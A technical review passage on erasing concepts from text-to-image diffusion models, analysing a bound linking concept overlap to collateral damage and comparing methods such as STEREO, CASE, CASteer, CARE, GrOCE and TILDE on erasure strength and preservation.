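The proof assumes that generation is smooth. Let g be the probability that a picture contains a given concept. Between any two prompts, or between the original and the edited model, g may differ by at most L times the distance between the activations. If L is 0.01, for example, lowering the probability from 1 to 0 requires moving the activation by at least 100. The proof also assumes a minimum displacement: successful erasure moves every activation in the target's region by at least some distance Δ. The bound then follows in three steps:

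1. A prompt in the target's region produced the target with probability 1 before the edit and at most ε afterwards. By smoothness, its activation has moved by at least (1 − ε)/L, so Δ is at least that large.
2. Other concepts share a fraction κ of the target's region. Suppose that at least a fraction κ of their prompts have activations in the shared part. Those activations move by at least Δ too.
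3. The average movement over all the other concepts' prompts is therefore at least κΔ, which gives

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Whenever κ is above 0, this rules out ε = 0 and γ = 0 together.

The proof relies most on smoothness, since its first step derives the minimum displacement from it. Wang and colleagues tested smoothness by changing the prompts of the unedited model, and no pair of prompts required an L above 0.174. The proof, however, compares the same prompt in two different models. An edit might remove the horse in a later layer without changing the measured activation. SEOT, which alters the prompt's text vectors, may be such a case. The team reports that SEOT erased castles from 98% of the pictures whose prompts named them, but had no measurable effect at the layer used for displacement, where the theorem requires movement.

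ε is also defined by the worst case, so if one adversarial prompt reliably makes the model generate a horse again, ε is 1 and the bound falls to zero. The experiments instead use an average over indirect prompts.

### From the target's region to other prompts

The second step of the proof needs a separate regularity assumption, because κ is a share of the horse's region, while the average in γ is taken over the prompts of other concepts. Wang and colleagues assume that those prompts land in the overlap with probability at least κ. They say this holds when each concept's activations spread roughly evenly through its region.

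Spreading prompts evenly across concepts is not enough to support the theorem's claim. The paper's main vocabulary has 65 concepts. Excluding the horse leaves 64, seven of which are its neighbours. If every prompt for those seven lands in the overlap and no other prompt does, the share of prompts in the overlap is 7/64, or 11%, while κ is 0.81. The guaranteed movement is then about a seventh of what the theorem claims.

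Averaging only over neighbours, as the experiments do, reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it. If the volumes are 10 for the horse's region, 40 for the neighbours' regions together and 8 for the overlap, then κ is 0.8, but only 20% of evenly spread neighbour prompts fall in the overlap.

Let q be the true share of other concepts' prompts that fall in the overlap. The same steps then give a weaker theorem, γ ≥ q(1 − ε)/L. Erasure and preservation still cannot both be perfect if q is above zero, but it no longer follows that the damage grows in proportion to κ.

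The overlap also includes donkey prompts whose activations are close to those of horse prompts. The proof assumes that an edit moves the donkey activations as far as the horse activations. But an edit that depends on the prompt's text could treat "horse" and "donkey" differently even if their activations are nearly the same.

Theoretical work on unlearning outside image models supports the general idea that overlap limits clean erasure. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) studies the removal of individual training examples and finds that when the examples to forget and those to keep push a model's weights in similar directions, forgetting the first group damages what the model learned from the second. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives limits on how much information a set of representations can retain once an attribute such as gender has been erased.

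### Putting numbers into the bound

Wang and colleagues tested the bound directly by measuring how far five fine-tuning methods moved the activations of neighbour prompts. STEREO suits the test best because it erased all five targets almost completely. With ε = 0 and L = 0.0034, the bound is 0.81/0.0034, or about 238, for horse and 0.27/0.0034, or about 79, for castle. The measured displacements were 233.4 for horse and 75.9 for castle.

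| Target | κ, middle layer | Bound with L = 0.0034 | Measured displacement | L implied by the measurement | κ, layer of the measurement | L implied with that κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 79 | 75.9 | 0.0035 | 0.39 | 0.0050 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 226 | 234.2 | 0.0032 | 0.36 | 0.0015 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 238 | 233.4 | 0.0034 | 0.61 | 0.0025 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 241 | 240.9 | 0.0033 | 0.91 | 0.0036 |
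| Dog | 0.89 | 262 | 257.0 | 0.0034 | 0.76 | 0.0029 |

(Some measurements fall slightly below the bound because the implied values of L use STEREO's average leakage, ε = 0.035, instead of zero.)

The evidence is that nearly the same L fits all five targets for STEREO. The implied values of L vary by 7.8%, compared with 24% to 57% for the other four methods. The close match alone is not evidence, because L comes from these same measurements.

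This near constancy is fragile. The four animals have similar κ values and similar displacements, so their ratios would be similar anyway, and most of the contrast comes from castle. A bigger problem is that κ and the displacement come from different layers. The last two columns use the κ that the team reports for the layer where they measured displacement. With those values, the implied L varies more than threefold, and castle has a higher κ than cat.

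The value of 0.174 from the unedited model allows a more independent check, at the layer where the team normally measures κ. It is on a different scale from 0.0034 because those activations are averages over patches. With ε = 0.05, the horse's activations should move by at least 5.5 and its neighbours' by at least 4.4. TRUST, which fine-tunes only the neurons most associated with the target, moved them by 15.8 and 8.8, and unrelated concepts by 3.1. The shifts for the horse and its neighbours are consistent with the bound but well above the minimums.

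Even a correct bound on displacement would not limit visible damage, because smoothness guarantees only that small movements have small effects, and the effects of large movements may vary. When dog was the target, ESD and STEREO moved the neighbours' activations by similar amounts (235.4 and 257.0), but the model could still draw 93.5% of the neighbours after ESD and only 1.8% after STEREO. For castle, STEREO moved activations less than ESD did but caused far more damage.

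### Thirteen methods on five targets

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues erased each of the five targets from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had CLIP assign every picture one of the 65 labels. Neighbour preservation is the rate at which CLIP recognises the neighbours after erasure, as a percentage of the rate before. Indirect recovery is the share of pictures that still show the target when the prompt leaves out its name but includes words that often accompany it, such as "jockey" and "saddle".

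| Method | Unlearning accuracy | Neighbours preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| SalUn | 93.7 | 58.4 | 90.2 |
| EraseDiff | 79.4 | 73.4 | 95.8 |
| Concept Pinpoint Eraser | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |
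| SEOT | 82.6 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| SAeUron | 78.4 | 59.0 | 89.2 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 58.8 | 89.1 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 |

All figures are percentages averaged over the targets, but SAeUron's average excludes castle, for which it had no result. STEREO's reported average is 99.8, but its scores for the individual targets average 98.5. This difference does not affect the comparison. Of the methods new here, RECE extends UCE by searching for text vectors that restore the target, AdvUnlearn trains against adversarial prompts, and SAFREE filters the prompt's text vectors during generation.

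No method averaged both above 90 on erasure and above 80 on neighbours. TRUST came closest, falling less than four points short on neighbours. SEOT preserved neighbours well, but the target reappeared in 24.5% of images from indirect prompts, compared with 3.5% for STEREO.

For single targets, three results passed both marks: SEOT and AdvUnlearn on castle, and ESD on snake, one of five targets the team added later. This fits the theory, because castle and snake have the lowest κ of the ten targets (0.27 and 0.37). But two of the three successes are clean only when the prompt names the target. The unedited model drew a castle for 9.5% of indirect prompts, and after SEOT it still drew one for 6.5%. For snake, the rate was 6.0% before ESD and 6.8% after. Only AdvUnlearn on castle removed most of the leakage, leaving 1.0%.

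Whether damage rises with κ depends on the method. STEREO's neighbour preservation fell as κ rose, from 32.0% for castle to 27.6% for cat, 14.7% for horse, 13.8% for bear and 1.8% for dog. But ESD preserved neighbours best for dog, the most entangled target. For the five later targets, average preservation across four methods fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

### Is a labrador collateral damage?

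The neighbours of "dog" in this experiment are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, which are all dogs. Someone who wanted a model to forget dogs would presumably want it to forget labradors too, so STEREO's score of 1.8% may largely reflect thorough erasure.

The same problem affects the trend. Judging by their names, all five of dog's neighbours are kinds of the target, as are four of bear's five, four of horse's seven and one of cat's five (kitten). Castle's neighbours are mostly other buildings, such as palaces and cathedrals. STEREO preserves neighbours less well as the share that are kinds of the target rises, so the trend could reflect the choice of neighbours as easily as entanglement. Much of horse's κ also comes from neighbours that are themselves horses. "Mare" alone covers 78% of the target's activations, compared with 41% for "donkey" and 30% for "zebra".

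For snake, by contrast, all seven neighbours are themselves snakes, so ESD's "clean" result is a model that rarely draws a snake when prompted with the word "snake" but still draws pythons and cobras. CLIP gives each picture a single label, so a picture of a python counts as a preserved neighbour and never as a leaked snake.

Some of the collateral damage is certainly real. Losing kittens alone could not bring preservation down to 27.6%, because cat's other neighbours are lynx, leopard, tiger and cheetah. STEREO also ruined most of castle's neighbours. The experiment gives good evidence that strong erasure tends to harm similar concepts, but much weaker evidence that κ determines how badly it harms them.

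### SDXL and Flux

The evidence from newer models is thinner, because Wang and colleagues tested only ESD on them, with three targets each. On SDXL, neighbour preservation again fell as κ rose:

| Target on SDXL | κ | Unlearning accuracy | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.65 | 99 | 90.9 |
| Castle | 0.72 | 91 | 85.0 |
| Dog | 0.92 | 77 | 77.1 |

Cat and castle both pass the marks of 90 and 80 here. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, no target with a κ of 0.52 or more passed both marks under any method with published single-target results. Developers therefore cannot apply one model's threshold for "too entangled to erase" to another model.

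Flux has no separate cross-attention layer to probe. A substitute measure gave an overlap of 0.99 between an airplane and a teapot, so it doesn't distinguish related concepts from unrelated ones. Yet ESD damaged mainly related concepts on Flux, preserving only 36% to 41% of neighbours but at least 95% of unrelated concepts. Erasing castle damaged its neighbours almost as much as erasing dog did. The same estimator showed no overlap in the vectors from Flux's T5 text encoder, so if overlap causes this damage, the overlap probably arises inside the image network.

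### Why a linear correction spreads

Some erasure methods, such as MACE, change the key and value projections of cross-attention. *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument about these methods on the fact that the change is linear. If E holds a prompt's text vectors and ΔW is the change to a projection, the projection's output changes by ΔW·E. A correction that shifts the output by 10 for a vector pointing fully in the target's direction therefore also shifts it by 2 for a vector whose component in that direction is a fifth as large.

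They prove that the change in the layer's output is at most a weighted sum of ‖ΔW·E‖ for the keys and for the values. Erasure needs this quantity to be large for the target, and preservation needs it to be small for everything else. To see how small it can get, they model the text vectors of all remaining concepts as a set of clusters. Cluster r has centre μ_r, spread σ_r and share π_r of the vectors. The average is then

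E[‖ΔW·E‖²] = C‖ΔW‖² + Σ π_r‖ΔW·μ_r‖², with C = Σ π_r σ_r²

Here E means an average. The second term is zero if ΔW has no effect on the cluster centres, but the first remains as long as the clusters have any spread, and it grows with the size of the correction.

This does not prove that linear methods must damage something, because the result only limits how large the change in the layer's output can be, and the actual change may be smaller. The model also assumes that text vectors are spread equally in every direction. If real vectors avoid some directions, a correction can use those directions.

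Two linear methods try to do that. *SPEED* (2025) restricts the correction to directions that have no effect on a chosen set of concepts, which reduces the error on that set to zero. HOSE, by Wei and colleagues, uses a similar restriction that differs for each layer. It computes the matrix C_P·C_Pᵀ, where C_P contains the text vectors of the concepts to keep, and allows changes only along eigenvectors with very small eigenvalues, the directions those concepts hardly use. HOSE cut harmful pictures by 80%, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge some loss of image quality. Such guarantees cover only the concepts in the chosen set, and each linearly independent vector added to the set leaves fewer directions for erasing.

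Lee and colleagues instead make the correction nonlinear. For each target, they train a small gate that computes a value between 0 and 1 for each token, based on how the prompt's tokens relate to one another, and they multiply the correction by that value. The gate should open for "Bill Clinton" and stay shut for "Bill Murray", although both contain "Bill". One loss moves the target's keys and values towards those of a replacement, and another keeps the correction near zero for similar concepts. Repeated rounds of adversarial training make the gate harder to evade.

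After Concept Pinpoint Eraser removed 50 celebrities, a classifier recognised them in 0.37% of pictures and 100 other celebrities in 88.26%, compared with 90.86% for the unedited model. Without the gate, the figures were 9.83% and 83.96%. Methods differed more in how well they preserved concepts from another domain. After Concept Pinpoint Eraser removed 100 artists' styles, the classifier still recognised celebrities in 89.80% of pictures, compared with 10.79% after MACE and 3.71% after UCE. Forget-Me-Not kept 86.46%, but it barely weakened the styles, whose CLIP score fell only from 29.63 to 28.20.

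In the thirteen-method comparison, Concept Pinpoint Eraser preserved the most neighbouring concepts of any method with an unlearning accuracy above 99%, but it still lost more than a quarter of them. A gate can separate two people who share a first name more easily than "dog" from "labrador".

Other methods can also be improved before they reach any limit. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) compares its method, CARE, with the earlier AdaVD. When Snoopy was the only target, CARE erased him more strongly and did less damage to all five concepts it was meant to keep, including Mickey Mouse. When Snoopy and Mickey were both targets, CARE still preserved other concepts better but erased Mickey less strongly (a CLIP score of 22.55, compared with 19.93 for AdaVD). AdaVD was evidently not at the limit for Snoopy, while the result for Mickey looks more like a trade-off between erasure and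 preservation.

### The church that stayed

A concept might also resist erasure because it is broad, whether or not it overlaps with others. Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, suggest this explanation for "church". Their method takes four photographs of the target and adjusts the text encoder so that the model gets worse at predicting the noise in them. It stops after four or five passes, before the encoder changes much. In under ten seconds it turned the Eiffel Tower into a generic tower and Snoopy into an ordinary dog, but it failed on churches and parachutes.

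Fuchi and Takagi say the failure may come from the large area that "church" occupies in the encoder's vector space. They did not measure that area, and they offer no separate explanation for parachutes, which look much more alike than churches do. Four photographs may have been too few to represent churches, or the training may have been too short. "Banana" disappeared only at the end of the fifth pass, well after Snoopy and the Eiffel Tower, which Fuchi and Takagi attribute to how often common nouns appear in training data.

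Other methods don't have this problem, since *Unlearn in Context* reports near-perfect erasure of single objects, including churches. A wide area also doesn't imply a high κ, because κ measures the share of a region that other concepts cover, not the region's size. Of the ten targets, castle is the most similar to church, and it has the lowest κ.

### What styles and ideas would require

All ten targets in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* are objects. The paper suggests that Monet's style would have a high κ because other Impressionists' styles are so close to it, but it does not measure this. A high κ is not a sign of abstraction either, since sunglasses score 0.99 and eyes 0.97, and both have a name, a clear outline and a fairly fixed look.

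To show that κ explains why styles resist erasure, researchers would first have to measure it for styles and objects in the same model and layer, and find that it is higher for styles. They would then have to show that leakage or damage rises with κ among targets erased equally strongly, using neighbours that are not simply versions of the target. One existing result is evidence against this explanation, because erasing an artist's style harms distant concepts almost as much as close ones. If overlap caused the damage, the close ones should suffer most.

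A picture belongs to a concept's region if a detector finds the concept in it, so κ for a political idea such as communism would depend on what the detector counts as communist. A picture of a May Day parade also contains communism, flags and a crowd at once, so its activation falls in all three regions. κ would then be high even if the model represented each of the three separately. To show that entanglement makes communism hard to erase, researchers would need prompts for ordinary flags and crowds, with nothing communist in the pictures, whose activations still fall inside communism's region.

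## Describing a concept by more than its name

The limit that κ describes would apply however a method identifies its target. But many methods leave part of a concept untouched for the simpler reason that they identify it only by name. To measure how little of a concept one name covers, *Unlearn in Context* added random noise to the text vectors of "a photo of Church". At a noise ratio of 0.3, a classifier's first guess was still "church" for 75% of the pictures, compared with 86% without noise. Many nearby text vectors therefore produce churches, and after training on one of them, the others can still do so.

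Forget-Me-Not's concept inversion replaces the target's name with artificial tokens learned from pictures, but these tokens are also a fixed set. EraseAnything++ adds synonyms, which some targets lack. Other methods describe the target more fully, using many wordings or the model's internal activity.

### Many wordings

An obvious remedy is to train on many prompts for the target instead of one. *Unlearn in Context* reports that this erases more but also does more damage. For example, if training moves "Henry Cavill waving" towards a plain replacement such as "a man", the model learns to forget waving as well as Cavill. The team's solution is to put the same context on both sides:

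L = ‖ε_θ(context + target) − ε_ref(context + anchor)‖²

Here ε_θ is the noise prediction of the model being trained and ε_ref is that of the original. "Henry Cavill waving" now moves towards "a man waving", so the two prompts differ only in the part to be erased. The team tested this by erasing five objects with ESD:

| Training prompts | Targets erased | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 89.1% | 47.0% |
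| Varied prompts, plain replacement | 98.7% | 35.0% |
| Varied prompts, matching replacement | 95.4% | 73.0% |

A language model writes the contexts, and a filter keeps the ones where the image model reliably draws the target. For a style, the contexts vary the subject, as in "an art of a fox in the style of Van Gogh". Moderately complex contexts worked best, and the most complex ones weakened erasure.

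Matched prompts do not suit methods like UCE, which calculate new weights directly from text vectors. For these, the team blends the target's vectors with those of related terms such as "an actor", and adds the related terms to the list of concepts to preserve. The target makes up 99.9% of the blend, so the longer preservation list may matter more than the blending. With these changes, UCE erased ten celebrities more thoroughly but did worse on one of four measures of preservation. It also left the character Mario slightly easier to recognise.

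Nudity is the best test of abstract concepts here, because I2P prompts often imply it without naming it. The unedited model produced 743 exposed body parts. The original ESD reduced that to 377 and the modified version to 212, while for UCE the counts were 253 and 196. Across celebrities, objects, characters, nudity and styles, the modified methods did better than the originals in 37 of 50 comparisons, tied in 6 and did worse in 7. The tests did not cover violence, hate or political ideas.

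GrOCE, by Han and colleagues, edits the prompt and leaves the model alone. It treats the text encoder's vocabulary as a graph in which words with similar vectors are linked. A score then spreads outwards from the target:

s = exp(−φL) y

The vector y marks the target's position in the graph, L is a matrix that encodes the links, and φ controls how far the score spreads. A word scores highly if many short paths connect it to the target, even without a direct link. GrOCE groups the eight highest-scoring words with the target and measures how closely each token in the prompt relates to this group. It deletes tokens whose relatedness exceeds a threshold and passes only the rest to the image model.

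Han and colleagues erased violence, shooting and pornography together. The first three columns below give CLIP scores, and the last gives the FID between pictures of Hello Kitty before and after erasure, so lower is better throughout:

| Method | Violence | Pornography | Shooting | Change to Hello Kitty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 29.21 | 28.39 | 27.37 | – |
| GrOCE | 19.34 | 18.21 | 16.23 | 0 |
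| AdaVD | 21.06 | 20.63 | 20.92 | 5.93 |
| MACE | 19.35 | 19.52 | 20.47 | 89.74 |
| Concept ablation | 23.58 | 24.86 | 27.42 | 51.41 |

In a separate test, GrOCE lowered the score for Van Gogh's style from 29.01 to 23.28, a smaller drop than for violence. But prompts that name the target make this method look better than it is, because once GrOCE has deleted "violence" from a prompt, the picture is unlikely to match the original wording. The perfect score for Hello Kitty is also guaranteed, because a prompt that loses no words produces exactly the same picture.

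A prompt whose words are violent only in combination, such as "a man lying face down in a red puddle", is harder to handle. GrOCE evaluates tokens one at a time, so it would probably leave this prompt intact. A graph of words should work better for smiles and running, since a short list of near-synonyms covers most direct requests for them. The graph can also group words too broadly. In the paper's illustration, the group for "bear" includes "panda".

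### Internal activity

A paraphrase changes the text vectors, but if it leads to the same picture, the activity inside the image network should be similar. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, uses this idea in a method called PURE. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, describe a later version under the name CASE. To erase Van Gogh's style, CASE works as follows:

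1. Write six short prompts for the target, such as "painting by Van Gogh", and the same six for each of nine painters to keep.
2. Generate pictures from every prompt, using 10 different starting noises and 10 steps each. At each step, record the output of every cross-attention layer and average it over the image patches. The target's six prompts yield 600 vectors per layer.
3. Use singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the target's vectors, keeping enough to account for 95% of their variation. Put these directions in the columns of a matrix V_F. The matrix P_F = V_F V_Fᵀ then extracts the part of any vector that lies along them.
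4. Build P_R in the same way from the vectors of the painters to keep.
5. Calculate the operator E, where I is the identity matrix:

E = I − P_F(I − P_R)

6. Multiply the layer's key and value projections by E.

The factor I − P_R first sets aside the part of a vector that lies in the directions of the painters to keep. P_F then projects the remainder onto the target's directions, and E subtracts that projection from the original vector. A vector that lies entirely within the retained directions is unchanged.

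This protection weakens erasure when the target resembles something on the list. Suppose there is one retained direction, r = (1, 0), and one target direction, f = (0.6, 0.8). E leaves r alone and turns f into 0.36f, so 36% of the target's signal survives. In general, the surviving fraction is the squared cosine of the angle between r and f, so f would disappear completely if the two were at right angles.

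Multiplying the value projection by E edits the layer's output fairly directly. The reason for also applying E to the keys is less clear, because the keys affect only where each patch attends.

Moon and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the short prompts and tested them on more natural ones to check whether activity generalises better than text. When both used only six vectors to describe the target, the classifier based on text vectors recognised 12.0% of prompts for the target, and the one based on activity 64.3%.

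They then tested CASE on their group's *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, using 10,000 varied prompts per target. The table shows how often a detector found the target, averaged over three targets each for styles, characters and celebrities. The last column shows how often it found other painters' styles when prompts asked for them:

| Method | Styles | Characters | Celebrities | Nudity | Other styles kept |
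|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 65.5% | 85.5% | 68.5% | 37.7% | 63.6% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 1.4% | 7.8% | 15.2% | 40.8% |
| MACE | 18.9% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 6.0% | 45.4% |
| UCE | 37.2% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 19.6% | 14.0% |
| AdaVD | 34.7% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 38.2% | 63.7% |
| CASE | 20.7% | 7.7% | 10.2% | 1.6% | 60.1% |

CASE preserves other painters much better than ESD or MACE, though it isn't the strongest at erasing styles. After erasure with seven of the eight methods tested, styles kept a larger share of their original detection rate than characters or celebrities did. The results in *UnlearnCanvas*, which used photo filters and uniform prompts, suggested the opposite. With real painters and varied prompts, styles look harder to erase, but part of the difference may come from the detectors. For example, a vision-language model may classify many Post-Impressionist landscapes as being in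 Van Gogh's style.

The short templates did not suit nudity, so Moon and colleagues described it with 50 prompts from I2P. CASE then suppressed nudity better than any other method. Adversarial prompts from one attack still recovered it in 34.7% of cases, compared with at least 83% for the other seven methods. But there was no obvious list of similar concepts to keep, so the team used none, and the score for preserving related concepts fell from 60.9% to 40.2%.

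Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, also use cross-attention outputs, but they correct them while the picture is being generated. They run pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as "a girl on a beach, nudity" and "a girl on a beach". The average difference between the outputs, scaled to length 1, is the steering vector s. The output c of each patch then becomes

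c − 2 · max(⟨s, c⟩, 0) · s

The product ⟨s, c⟩ measures how much of the concept the patch contains. If the product is 0, the patch doesn't change. Otherwise, the factor of 2 reverses the product's sign and keeps its size, so a value of 3 becomes −3.

Gaintseva and colleagues present the method, published at ICLR in 2026, as a way to erase both objects and abstract concepts such as styles. The evidence is good for some abstractions. After Van Gogh's style was erased, GPT-4o recognised it in 25% of pictures, down from 95%. It still recognised the other painters' styles in 86%, also down from 95%. For nudity, the detector found 7 exposed body parts in pictures from I2P prompts, compared with 646 for the unedited model.

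CASteer did less well on hate and violence. It cut the share of flagged pictures from 44.2% to 29.0% for hate prompts and from 46.3% to 27.8% for violence prompts, and Receler did slightly better on both. For this test, Gaintseva and colleagues averaged the steering vectors for several kinds of harm into one, which may have represented each kind less precisely. Every prompt pair also featured people, so the vector for "violence" might not capture a burning city with nobody in it.

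### Concepts with features of their own

A single direction can mix several concepts. Sparse autoencoders aim to separate these concepts into features, only a few of which are active at once. SAeUron, for example, finds the features most active for the target concept and multiplies them by negative numbers during generation.

This works well only if other concepts do not depend on the same features. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary training does not guarantee this. Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing activations from few features, which it can do efficiently by sharing features between similar concepts. When SAeUron erased "dogs in cartoon style", it also damaged flowers in cartoon style.

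Their method, SAEParate, adds a contrastive loss. With u_i as the normalised feature vector of example i, the loss for a pair of examples i and j of the same concept is

−log [ exp(u_i · u_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(u_i · u_k / τ) ]

The sum runs over all the other examples in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar examples. Minimising the loss makes the features of examples of the same concept more similar and those of different concepts less similar. Cartoon dogs and cartoon flowers count as different concepts, even though they share a style. The method weights each patch by the target's attention map to focus on the relevant part of the picture. This helps less with a style, because its map covers the whole picture.

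On *UnlearnCanvas*, Kim and colleagues report the largest gains for combinations of a style and an object. The method needs labelled examples of each concept, which the benchmark supplies. For communism, someone would have to label which flags, portraits and crowds belong to it. Even with those labels, training could separate communist crowds from other crowds only if the network's activity differed between them.

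*Concept Acupuncturist* uses features from a sparse autoencoder to train the model, then discards the autoencoder. It finds the cross-attention block most closely associated with the target, suppresses the target's features there and decodes the result. It then trains that block to produce the corrected output from its original input. Across four concepts on SDXL-Turbo, the method's rate of successful forgetting was on average 36.34 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. Training one block also took 46.4% less computation than a version that ran the full diffusion process.

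Nudity looks like a suitable target because its features were strongly active in one block. Nobody has shown the same for violence or a political idea.

### Sparing what the values share

A method can also remove the target concept from the values in cross-attention. AdaVD records the target's value vector and subtracts the part of a prompt's values that points in the same direction. But the vector for Van Gogh also contains features common to many painters, so subtracting all of it harms their styles too.

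CARE, the method in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, changes the direction. It collects the value vectors of M concepts to keep as the rows of a matrix B, and calculates

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

The inverse shrinks the parts of t that the retained concepts use heavily. A smaller γ protects them more, while a very large γ gives AdaVD's direction again. CARE then updates each value v:

v − δ · (⟨d, v⟩ / ⟨d, d⟩) · d

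The gate δ opens only when v is similar to the target's own value.

For example, let t = (1, 1), where the first coordinate is shared with other painters and the second is specific to Van Gogh. If BᵀB/M is 4.5 in the first coordinate and 0 in the second, and γ is 0.5, then d = (0.2, 2). If another painter's value is (1, 0) and the gate is fully open (δ = 1), AdaVD would turn that value into (0.5, −0.5), while CARE would leave it at about (0.99, −0.10).

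In the style tests, when Van Gogh's style was erased, CARE lowered its CLIP score to 23.63, compared with 24.87 for AdaVD. CARE changed pictures in the styles of Picasso, Monet and Caravaggio less than AdaVD did, but changed those in Warhol's style slightly more. When Picasso's style was erased, the two methods removed it equally well, and CARE did less damage to the styles of all the other painters.

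The CARE team tested characters, styles and celebrities, but not nudity or violence. The gate would probably make those harder to erase, because a prompt can imply nudity without containing any token whose value resembles the target's. AdaVD has a similar gate, and when Moon and colleagues tested it, nudity appeared as often as before.

### Choosing a replacement

Many of these methods still need an anchor. Chatthee and colleagues choose anchors by hand, such as "robot" for R2-D2. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) has a language model pick the target's parent category or, if there is no clear parent, a distinct concept of the same kind. The language model's instructions also require an anchor that the image model can draw clearly. This rule is hard to apply to violence, because a parent such as "conflict" is hard to picture without violence.

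The choice of anchor may hardly matter for simple targets. In a test on five CIFAR-10 classes, *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* reports that the target remained recognisable in 7.38% of pictures with an empty prompt as the anchor, 6.20% with a random anchor and 4.61% with the method's own choice. Even "car" worked as an anchor for erasing 100 celebrities, and it preserved other celebrities better than an empty prompt did.

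Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found larger differences. They took one target from each of five groups of related objects and tried seven anchors for each. For "English springer", a breed of dog, the results followed this pattern:

| Anchor | Result |
|---|---|
| A synonym | Little damage, but weak erasure |
| A related breed, such as "Clumber spaniel" | Good erasure and the least damage to other concepts |
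| An unrelated concept | More damage, much like an empty prompt |

Bui and colleagues therefore search for a close relative of the target that is not a synonym. With c_e as the target and c_t as a candidate anchor, the search looks for the c_t that maximises

‖ε_θ(c_e) − ε_ref(c_t)‖² + λ‖ε_θ(c_t) − ε_ref(c_t)‖²

while training adjusts the model to minimise the same quantity. A synonym scores low on the first term, because the model already draws it much like the target. The second term favours concepts that the erasure is disturbing, which tend to be the target's neighbours. The anchor can be a mixture of several words, so the target does not need a single natural opposite.

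Searching for an anchor does not guarantee good preservation. When *Unlearn in Context* compared five methods on ten celebrities, this method preserved other people worst, scoring 6.98 out of 100 for their likeness, compared with 31.68 for ESD. The rule of choosing a close relative that is not a synonym could also produce strange results for political ideas. For communism, it might select socialism or another revolutionary movement, and few developers would want a model that substitutes one ideology for another.

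*AutoAnchor* (2026) similarly requires an anchor that is neither too close to the target nor too remote from it. For "nude", "naked" is too close, and "Mickey Mouse" is too remote to guide training. The method starts from a related alternative and adjusts it, using cross-attention to measure how close it is to the target. *SELECT* (2025) also selects an anchor automatically before erasure, and argues that this choice helps set the boundary between what the model forgets and what it keeps.

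*GRACE* (2026) avoids a fixed anchor by deriving one from each prompt. If e_c is the CLIP vector of the prompt and e_s that of the target, both of length 1, the anchor is

e_c − (e_c · e_s) e_s

rescaled to length 1. This keeps the rest of the prompt's meaning, but it assumes that one direction in CLIP's text space represents the target.

George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, do without an anchor altogether. They look for the smallest change to the model's distribution of pictures that makes the target rare enough. If p_old(x | y) is the original probability of picture x for prompt y, and E(x) measures how strongly the picture shows the target, the answer is

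p_new(x | y) = p_old(x | y) · exp(−βE(x)) / Z(y)

β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(y) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that, for "a May Day parade", half of the pictures show a hammer and sickle, 30% show dancers and 20% show trade union banners. If the penalty multiplies the first group by 0.01 and leaves the others alone, the new shares are about 1%, 59% and 40%. Dancers are still one and a half times as common as union banners, and nobody had to decide what should replace the emblem.

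George and colleagues calculate E by using CLIP to compare each picture with a few short descriptions of the target. E is zero below a similarity threshold, so pictures that only slightly resemble the target carry no penalty. Training then adjusts a LoRA module so that each denoising step leads towards the new distribution. E depends on the picture, so the same penalty applies whether or not the prompt names the target.

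This method suits abstract concepts in principle, but its formula causes a problem when a prompt names the target directly. If 99.5% of the pictures for "a painting by Van Gogh" show his style, a strong penalty leaves mainly the other 0.5%, which may include the model's failures. The method also relies on CLIP, which is poor at judging brushwork, to recognise the target. George and colleagues report better preservation than earlier methods for objects, styles and characters, but did not test violence, hate or political ideas.

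### The price of a better description

Richer descriptions move some of the cost from training to preparation or to everyday use:

| Method | What the developer supplies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Unlearn in Context* | Contexts for the target and an anchor | Fine-tuning |
| GrOCE | The target's name | Under two seconds for ten concepts, plus a check of each prompt |
| CASE | Prompts for the target and for concepts to keep | Short generation runs |
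| CASteer | 50 to 210 pairs of prompts | Corrections during generation, or a change to the weights in some models |
| SAEParate | Labelled examples of many concepts | Training an autoencoder and running it for every picture |
| CARE | A set of concepts to keep | A small calculation for each picture |
| TILDE | Descriptions of the target and training prompts | Fine-tuning on generated pictures |

Intervening during generation can make pictures slower and more expensive to produce. *Concept Acupuncturist* reports that three such methods slowed SDXL-Turbo by 14.4% to 125.8%, which adds roughly $110 to $960 in computing costs per million pictures. Anyone who downloads the model can also remove a separate module or prompt filter. Changing the weights avoids both problems, which favours CASE and fine-tuning for publicly released models.

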